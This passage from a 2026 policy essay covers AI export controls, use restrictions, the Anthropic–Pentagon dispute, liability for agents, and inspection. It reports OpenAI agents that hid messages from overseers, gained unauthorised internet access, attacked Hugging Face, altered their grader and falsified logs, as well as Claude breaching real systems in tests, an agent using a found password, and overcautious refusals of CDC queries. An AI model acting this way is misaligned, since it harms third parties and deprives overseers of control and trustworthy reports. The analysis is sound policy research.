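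The list no longer has an entry for model weights. The Commerce Department may still be able to act against a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. That order came while the entry, 4E091, was formally in force, and it is unclear whether removing it would make a similar order harder to issue.

The November rule restricts computing power instead. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. A licence is also needed when somebody trains or supplies models for those companies through remote access, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing. A bill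 to give it clear authority has not passed, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether it can impose all of these requirements without such a law.

### Chinese weights in American companies

An export rule can only restrict what a country's own companies produce, and most of the strong open models now come from other countries. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). The two House chairmen, both Republicans, published their report on 20 November 2026 after asking American firms for seven months why they use these models.

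Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In August, 60 percent of the American demand passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This may greatly understate the use of open-weight models, because when a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, that use doesn't appear in anyone's billing records.

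The chairmen compare the trend with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model could be harder to remove, since a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing where it came from.

Their remedies show that one country can do little about weights that another country's companies give away. The committees would ban Chinese models from federal computer systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The federal government can enforce such rules fairly well because it is the customer or the funder. It has far less power over private firms, and a general ban on downloading or sharing the weights would face free-speech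 objections.

These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would not address misuse. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Rules on what companies such as DoorDash may install would not have affected the attack.

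Uren, whose article first appeared in Lawfare, finds the committees vague about what goes wrong when a careful company uses a Chinese model. DoorDash told them that it treats everything such a model produces as untrusted and checks the files for tampering, which would be sensible with an American model too. The chairmen make a stronger case about cyberattacks, though they overstate one point. They say that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, but their evidence is a Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview after five months, which is not a very different gap. However, a six-month lag now leads to a free, unrestricted equivalent of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

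Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks this is the better approach, since companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good alternative. The programme would probably reduce dependence on China, but it would also release more capable weights that no one could recall, some of them with skills distilled from closed models.

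Chinese policy could change as well. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. A company that already has the weights could physically keep running them but would have to find its next model elsewhere.

### Plutonium can be counted

Weapons treaties ban transfer in very broad terms. The Biological Weapons Convention bans transfer to "any recipient whatsoever" and, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids helping others to make the weapons. The ban on helping covers designs, parts and training, so a government cannot get round the treaty by sending everything except the finished weapon. An equivalent duty for AI, which no law in force comes close to imposing, might cover publishing dangerous weights, guarding them carelessly, or knowingly selling a model's answers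 to somebody who is using them to copy it.

Controls on nuclear transfers are enforceable largely because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, require large plants to make, and can be weighed by inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material actually there and investigate when some is missing. This kind of check would not detect the theft of model weights, because a thief would copy them and leave the originals in place.

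Nuclear knowledge leaks too, but the shortage of weapons material limits some of the damage. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. His network later sold equipment and a warhead design to Libya, which had still not enriched enough uranium for a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003. Stolen model weights are much closer to a finished product than a warhead design is, since the thief only needs chips to run them.

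Lamberth and Scharre doubted in 2023 that any regime could "bottle up" AI, given how widely it was spreading, but they listed limits on computing hardware among the ways to make an agreement verifiable. Chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so perhaps controlling them could limit AI as controlling plutonium limits nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable hope for training a model but a weaker one for running it. Training a model with a trillion parameters could occupy 50,000 chips for about seven weeks. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up 500 gigabytes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory on those chips, enough to hold it.

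The November export rule has a similar gap. Its limit is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing power, and an H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can offer Chinese companies about 760 of them before the rule applies:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight

Chip scarcity still matters for harms that need a lot of computing power. A government that stole a frontier model and wanted to run thousands of copies for research would need far more than 95 servers, as would a company trying to catch up the same way. The framework likewise predicts that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups. But a criminal gang looking for one flaw in one bank's software needs only one server, which it can rent.

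Security standards aim to prevent weights from being stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, proposed five levels of protection. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND thought reaching the highest level would take years of further work. Current rules are much less demanding. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum standard. The EU's code calls for protection against criminals and insiders but does not clearly require companies to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services.

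One way to protect model weights is to cap outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them, so that such large files take a long time to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Stealing it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take a little over two hours. At a hundredth of that speed it would take nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. The cap would hardly affect customers, because an answer of several hundred words is only about four kilobytes, and the slower connection can still send 300 of them a second. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They offer less protection against an employee who can reach the machines in person.

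A standard like this could be part of a licence. It is probably the most useful rule a government could write for this stage, because it applies while there are still few copies of the weights. However, it only binds developers that want to keep their weights private. If a rival abroad publishes a comparable model a few months later, the protected weights become much less worth stealing, and everyone the security measures were meant to keep out gains a similar capability.

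## Restrictions on use

Controls on transfer achieve little once a comparable model is free to download, but the people who run that model must still obey the law where they live. Three kinds of rule restrict use: laws that bind the user, terms and filters a developer imposes on all its customers, and terms it negotiates with a single customer.

### Laws that bind the user

Most laws that restrict how people use AI are older than AI. Someone who breaks into a bank's computers commits a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whether or not a model wrote the code. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks American fair-lending law even if software made the decision. Companies have also had little success blaming their software. In 2024 Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own bad answer. A tribunal disagreed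 and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Dickinson Wright.

The EU's AI Act adds a list of prohibited practices, in force since February 2025. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not predict that a person will commit a crime purely from a personality profile, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. The maximum fine is 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. This is more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The bans depend on the purpose of a system, so a general model that could guess a worker's mood from a photograph remains legal.

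An official enforcing a restriction on use needs to find out who used the model and for what, but not how many operations went into training it. That information is easier to get from a bank or a school than from a criminal.

### Filters and account monitoring

Developers also impose their own restrictions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided a lawsuit over Claude, describes three layers in the commercial product. Anthropic trains the model to behave as people intend, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and has customers accept a usage policy that lists forbidden applications.

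Most filters are classifiers that give each request or answer a score, such as the estimated probability that someone is seeking help with a weapon. The software lets the answer through if the score is low and blocks it if the score is high. For scores in between, the developer may record the exchange for review or pass the request to a more cautious model.

Somebody has to choose the cut-off, and the rarity of real attackers makes the choice painful. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 come from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones would produce:

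100 × 0.95 = 95 correct alarms

9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000 false alarms

Only about one flagged request in 500 is harmful, so the developer cannot sensibly close every account with a flagged request. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but let more attackers through.

Account monitoring helps because it shows what a user has done over time. A question about scanning a network is ordinary, but an account that scans 200 unrelated companies in one night and then tries stolen passwords on them is suspicious. Software can link the account to others that share a payment card or an internet address, and staff can then suspend them all. But by then the user already has some of the answers. A careful attacker can also divide the work between two companies' models, so that neither company sees anything odd.

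Even perfect monitoring would not reveal a user's purpose. An engineer testing an employer's network types much the same requests as a thief. The engineer has the owner's permission, but the conversation doesn't show that, and a thief can claim to have it too. Restrictions can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because a public-health agency's questions about disease can resemble a poisoner's. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

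Developers partly get round this by checking who the customer is instead, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. That is sensible when the customers are a few hundred organisations with reputations to lose. It works less well for unvetted independent researchers, and a trusted organisation can still have a dishonest employee.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A developer can also agree on special terms with an individual customer. The hardest test of such terms so far has been Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

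The department had used a government version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Its terms were looser than the public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but the company could not see them, and the scoring system could not block anything.

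In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

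Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The label is meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

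On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the statute at issue. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no back door into copies running on military systems. Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

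On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform authorised work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, Newsday reported.

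Both rulings stand, because they concern different statutes and the Washington court does not hear appeals from California. In practice the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

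The judges were partly worried about different things. Anthropic cannot alter a copy already running on a classified network, but it trains the next version, and a refusal learned in training stays in the weights wherever they are deployed. The statute covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the majority took this to include arranging or controlling it, whatever the motive. That reading has awkward consequences, though, because every supplier arranges how its product works. Anthropic's petition therefore argued that a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" now presumptively covers every government contractor, as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

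The government also has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do. That is a good reason for the department to switch suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for its own payroll.

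The two restrictions have so far protected very little. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company's limits on use bind only customers who need its product enough to accept them, and a government can usually find another product. Only a law could bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress should settle many of these questions, including who decides what "any lawful use" allows.

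Under "all lawful uses", the user judges its own conduct, as it does under most rules on wartime use of lawful weapons. Those rules have a weaker record than bans on having a weapon, though partly because armies refused to accept bans on the most useful weapons. Inspectors can find a forbidden shell in a depot, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon was asking Claude to do. The wartime record is a poorer guide to how a bank or a hospital will behave, because regulators and courts can fine them, while nobody has that kind of authority over a great power at war.

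### The case for regulating use alone

Some people would restrict how AI is used without regulating the models themselves. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, compares AI with a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks somebody with one, but does not dictate how to make hammers. AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot ensure that nobody misuses it, any more than the maker of a web browser can. He expects that if the law held makers responsible anyway, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build such tools. He would regulate use in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

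Restricting how AI is used avoids several problems with rules on models. Use restrictions need no compute threshold, so better algorithms cannot make them obsolete, and they apply equally to a model that somebody downloaded from China. They can also be strict about medical diagnosis without burdening a student who wants help with an essay.

An opinion article in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, proposed regulating AI by use, partly on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment makes American courts very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that require official permission before publication. If model weights are a form of expression, requiring a licence to publish them looks like requiring one to publish a book.

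The best precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export encryption software, and officials treated posting the code online as exporting it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

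Weights fit this reasoning less well. People read source code, but hardly anybody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers, and a court might well treat weights as a machine. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Grave danger can also justify restraining ordinary speech, at least briefly. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

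The constitutional argument is therefore serious but uncertain. It applies to a licence for open-weight release, but is much less useful to a developer that objects to a security standard, a licence for a training run, or a test of a model it will run only on its own servers.

### Burdens, delay and missing users

Rules on use spread the work of compliance over far more people than rules on models do. If a rule on models cost each of 15 developers $10 million a year, the total would be $150 million. A rule on users that cost each business only $1,000 a year would exceed that total once it covered more than 150,000 businesses, and the United States has about six million with employees. The 2025 Texas bill, which could have covered ordinary job advertisements, shows how easily a rule on use could reach that many. A narrow list of high-risk uses would keep the cost down, but the firms covered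 would still be responsible for a product they did not build. Lorica, who favours sector rules, concedes that it is hard to separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it.

Developers can increase the burden by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create separate liability for developers and deployers, and it includes a section on unconscionable limits to liability.

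Enforcement may also come too late to prevent harm. Some use rules apply in advance, such as the requirement that surgeons hold a licence, but criminals would ignore them. The threat of punishment does little to deter attackers in other countries, so regulating only use leaves more risk than also testing models before release.

Some harm has no user in the ordinary sense, though the hammer comparison assumes one. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports an account by Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. The company was training models by reinforcement learning, and the agents found that they could leave each other messages through a software package manager. They later gained unauthorised internet access and attacked Hugging Face for information about how their work was being graded, apparently to avoid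 being caught cheating. No customer had asked for this, so a use rule could cover the case only if it counted training as use and the developer as the user. Use rules also leave a gap when weights are stolen, because the law can forbid a thief from using them, but the useful rule is one that requires the developer to guard them.

### Reckless developers and reckless users

Prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone under the CFAA over the Hugging Face break-in, because they must prove that the defendant knowingly gained access without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee had told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once ran a cybersecurity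 unit at the Justice Department, would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks the ignorance defence may work only once, because a developer can hardly say that it didn't know after several such incidents.

Civil law is more flexible because a victim who cannot prove intent can sue for negligence, and regulators can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. Two suits against OpenAI are testing this flexibility. A nonprofit is suing under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If Florida won its suit over harm to the public, OpenAI would need something close to a licence to develop new models.

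Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its two main rules. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue operators and developers to stop violations.

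The bill would remove the need to prove that anybody intended a break-in. OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case, so the bill could have applied to it twice. But the bill is narrower than Hawley's speeches. He has compared agents with faulty products whose makers must pay for the harm they cause, which sounds like strict liability, where even a careful maker pays. The bill would cover only hacking, and only when the company was careless. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that empties its owner's bank account through a misunderstanding.

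A court would also have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, mostly from evidence about earlier stages, such as whether the developer tested the model for hacking and followed its own safety framework. Liability for use therefore works better alongside rules on testing than in place of them. Insurance could spread the cost of a disaster, and the panel that Keith covered discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for nuclear plants. Lorica doubts that insurers could price risks with so little history.

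#### Who is the user after three days?

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent on Monday to cut the cost of supplies and gives it access to the shop's email and bank account. The owner doesn't check on the agent after that, and on Thursday it finds a supplier's password in an old message, logs in to the supplier's system and changes the prices.

Existing civil law mostly holds the owner responsible for what an AI agent does. Dickinson Wright explains that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and that in nearly every state a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a business even if no human reviewed it. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper, which also argues that a system's autonomy alone should not mean that nobody is responsible.

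Deciding whether an agent's owner was reckless is harder. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents can now finish tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed supervision (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A law that expected the owner to approve every step would in practice ban such agents. It is fairer to judge how the owner set up the agent, such as whether it needed access to the bank account and whether it had a spending limit. If the agent used a password it came across, the model already had that tendency when the owner bought it, so that part of the blame belongs to the developer. The vendor that built the scaffold may share it, and with an open-weight model the developer may have no connection to the sale.

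Some banks are already making customers responsible if an outside agent misbehaves in their accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that AI's creators should be liable for what they build. The banks' trade group worries about prompt injection, in which a fraudster hides instructions in something the agent reads. The agent's owner is then the victim of a stranger who is directing it.

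A bill from Senator Mark Warner on agents that act for consumers online would make some of these cases easier to resolve. It would require the agents to keep real-time records of what they do and forbid them to pass on their authority without the user's express consent, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Providers would also have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, CyberScoop reports. The bill does not settle when an agent's acts legally bind its user, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. Even within their own systems, most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running or who built them, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

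## Checking compliance at each stage

Regulators often learn about AI misuse from victims, such as a bank that lost money or an applicant who was refused a loan. Violations at earlier stages rarely have a victim who could complain, so inspectors have to look for traces of the activity.

| Stage | Observable sign | Who can see it | Main way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips, electricity use, cloud rental records | Chip sellers, power companies, cloud companies, satellites | Split the run among several sites, or reach the same ability with less computing |
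| Testing | Logs of what the model did | The developer, and outside testers for their own tests | Test half-heartedly, or leave out some logs |
| Internal use | Records of staff access and of what agents did | The developer, and anyone it lets in | Label capabilities research as safety work |
| Release | The service itself | Everyone | Change the model after launch |
| Transfer of weights | Almost nothing, except perhaps unusual network traffic | The developer, if it is watching | Copy the file slowly, or carry it out on a drive |
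| Hosted use | Requests, answers and account details | The company that runs the model | Spread requests among several providers, or run a downloaded model |

Training is the easiest stage to detect from outside because it takes so much equipment. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a run on 50,000 chips draws about 70 megawatts, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes. Satellite images and power company records can show a site of that size, but not whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. A developer could also divide the run among ten sites of 7 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary data centres, although training across distant sites is harder to engineer.

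Test logs are good evidence if somebody reads them, but there are a great many. In July 2026 Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and it found three cases in which Claude had got into real companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that the company found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would take a person about 77 working years, so an inspector would also have to rely on AI, possibly a model from the company under inspection.

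Logs can also be false. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on a United Nations panel's account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. The agents had altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An inspector should therefore want a separate system to record what an agent does, and should ask how long the company takes to act on a warning sign.

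Outsiders see almost nothing of how AI companies use their models internally. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The company disclosed the gap in its risk report in August 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but an inspector without access to its systems would have had little chance of finding the gap.

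Even perfect records are of limited use unless a rule forbids some of the conduct they record. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies to advance AI safety, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Release is simple to detect, since a regulator can open an account. It is harder to tell whether the model customers use is the one the company tested. An inspector with access to the servers could compare the two models' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the fingerprint. No such check can confirm that a customer has deleted every copy of a licensed model as promised, because the customer can show an inspector an empty disk and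 keep another copy elsewhere.

When a provider hosts the model, its logs are the richest evidence at any stage and also the most private, because they include what people have told a chatbot about their health and work. A regulator could still check that a developer is running its monitoring properly by looking at statistics and a sample of cases, without reading everyone's conversations.

### What nuclear inspectors do

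Inspectors have more than 50 years of experience with a similar problem in nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines nuclear arms control for ideas that could work for AI.

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, compare it with the accounts, and check that the buildings match their plans. Between visits, they monitor the sites with cameras and seals. To find secret sites, they rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which they then investigate.

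The United States and the Soviet Union checked some of their arms limits with satellites alone. Under later treaties, they also exchanged lists of their weapons and their locations, and sent inspectors to confirm the lists. A network of about 300 stations checks for banned nuclear tests by detecting the waves and airborne particles that an explosion releases.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of these three purposes. Those systems caught all of the few known attempts at serious violations, though undiscovered violations would not be counted. Weaker systems did fail. Before the 1990s, inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

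For AI, Baker considers only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, and thinks much of the nuclear approach could carry over. Governments would declare where their large data centres are, which should be no harder for them to accept than disclosing missile bases was for both superpowers. Inspectors would count the chips and check them for tampering. By a rough calculation, this would cost governments about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The rules could then restrict what the chips do. In one of Baker's examples, a developer would have to stop training a model once its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark.

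Counting chips does not show what they have been used for. Uranium enriched for a bomb is measurably different from uranium for a power station, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks like one that trained a permitted model. Baker therefore relies on mechanisms built into the chips, drawing on a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. In Shavit's design, a chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is using, and the developer keeps records of its training runs. An inspector can later check whether the fingerprints match runs the developer declared.

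An inspector would need to check only a small sample. Suppose a company has 500,000 declared chips and uses 50,000 of them for a secret run. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of those chips is:

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5 percent

If the secret run used only 5,000 chips, the inspector would have to sample about 460 chips to have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one from the run. But sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about, so it would miss 5,000 smuggled chips in an undeclared building, much as inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme. Governments would therefore also have to track chips from the factory onward.

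Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing inspection methods that are secure, affordable and protective of company secrets, and on governments starting with a limited system that they can expand quickly. Baker also expected governments to be less willing to pay for checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they saw AI as less of a threat to their security.

Companies now train some frontier models with less computing than regulators expected. Inspectors who track chips may therefore learn more about a company's total computing than about how dangerous a particular model is. That total would still help to enforce a cap on the company's research computing.

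### Changes after the inspectors leave

A permitted weapon and a banned one may differ only in their software. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a government could pass an inspection and then update the software once the inspectors had gone, much faster than it could build another missile or enrichment plant. They think inspections will remain a weak option until somebody solves this.

They suggest two possible solutions. The first is to fit military systems with devices that alert inspectors whenever the software changes. This would require further technical progress and governments willing to accept permanent monitoring. It could also be dangerous just before a conflict, when other governments might mistake an ordinary update for a violation of the agreement. The second is to put the approved code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. This might suit a missile that does one job for 20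 years, but it would be a poor fit for an AI model that its developer improves every few weeks.

AI companies face the same problem in routine work. An inspector might confirm that agents need a person's approval before they start a training job, and the next day an engineer could remove that requirement by editing one line of a settings file. A fingerprint of the weights would not reveal this, because the weights would be the same. It would reveal a retrained model, but developers retrain their models so often that inspectors would learn little from an alert for every change unless they could also retest the model.

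A national regulator does have some advantages over treaty inspectors. It can question employees, punish false statements, station inspectors in the building permanently, and make a company keep records that its own engineers cannot edit. Several people would usually know about a change like Tuesday's, and any of them might report it.

### What outside checks have found

The most developed outside checks so far have been METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

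METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. This pilot showed that competitors will sometimes let the same outsider examine them.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples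 left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR agreed with the rating but not with much of the case for it. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance will no longer hold as they improve. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology in response to Anthropic's comments. The review came out 97 days after the date it assessed, which is a long time when a company releases a new model every few months.

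#### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

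Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Both companies choose their own reviewers, according to CNA.

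These terms are much better than those of the October review, but their value will depend on how narrow the redactions are. METR had accepted a broader right to redact for its November assessment, and Anthropic used it to remove most of the key evidence.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that evaluators still get access at each company's discretion, far from the standards of independence that apply to bank examiners. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that a bank cannot choose whether to pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product or stop a dividend. An evaluator working inside an AI company can report a problem but has no power to stop anything.

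Ajeya Cotra's more basic worry is that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. A company may, for example, report good scores on an alignment benchmark when its training has only taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Accountants can check a balance sheet because their profession agrees on what it must contain. Until AI has similar standards, even an honest auditor with full access may be unable to say whether a model is safe. The auditor could still confirm simpler facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised.

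#### The accord and the California law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, has four layers of control. These are, in order, the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks it, outside evaluators, and a board committee that has to ensure the company fixes any problems. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not break into other systems.

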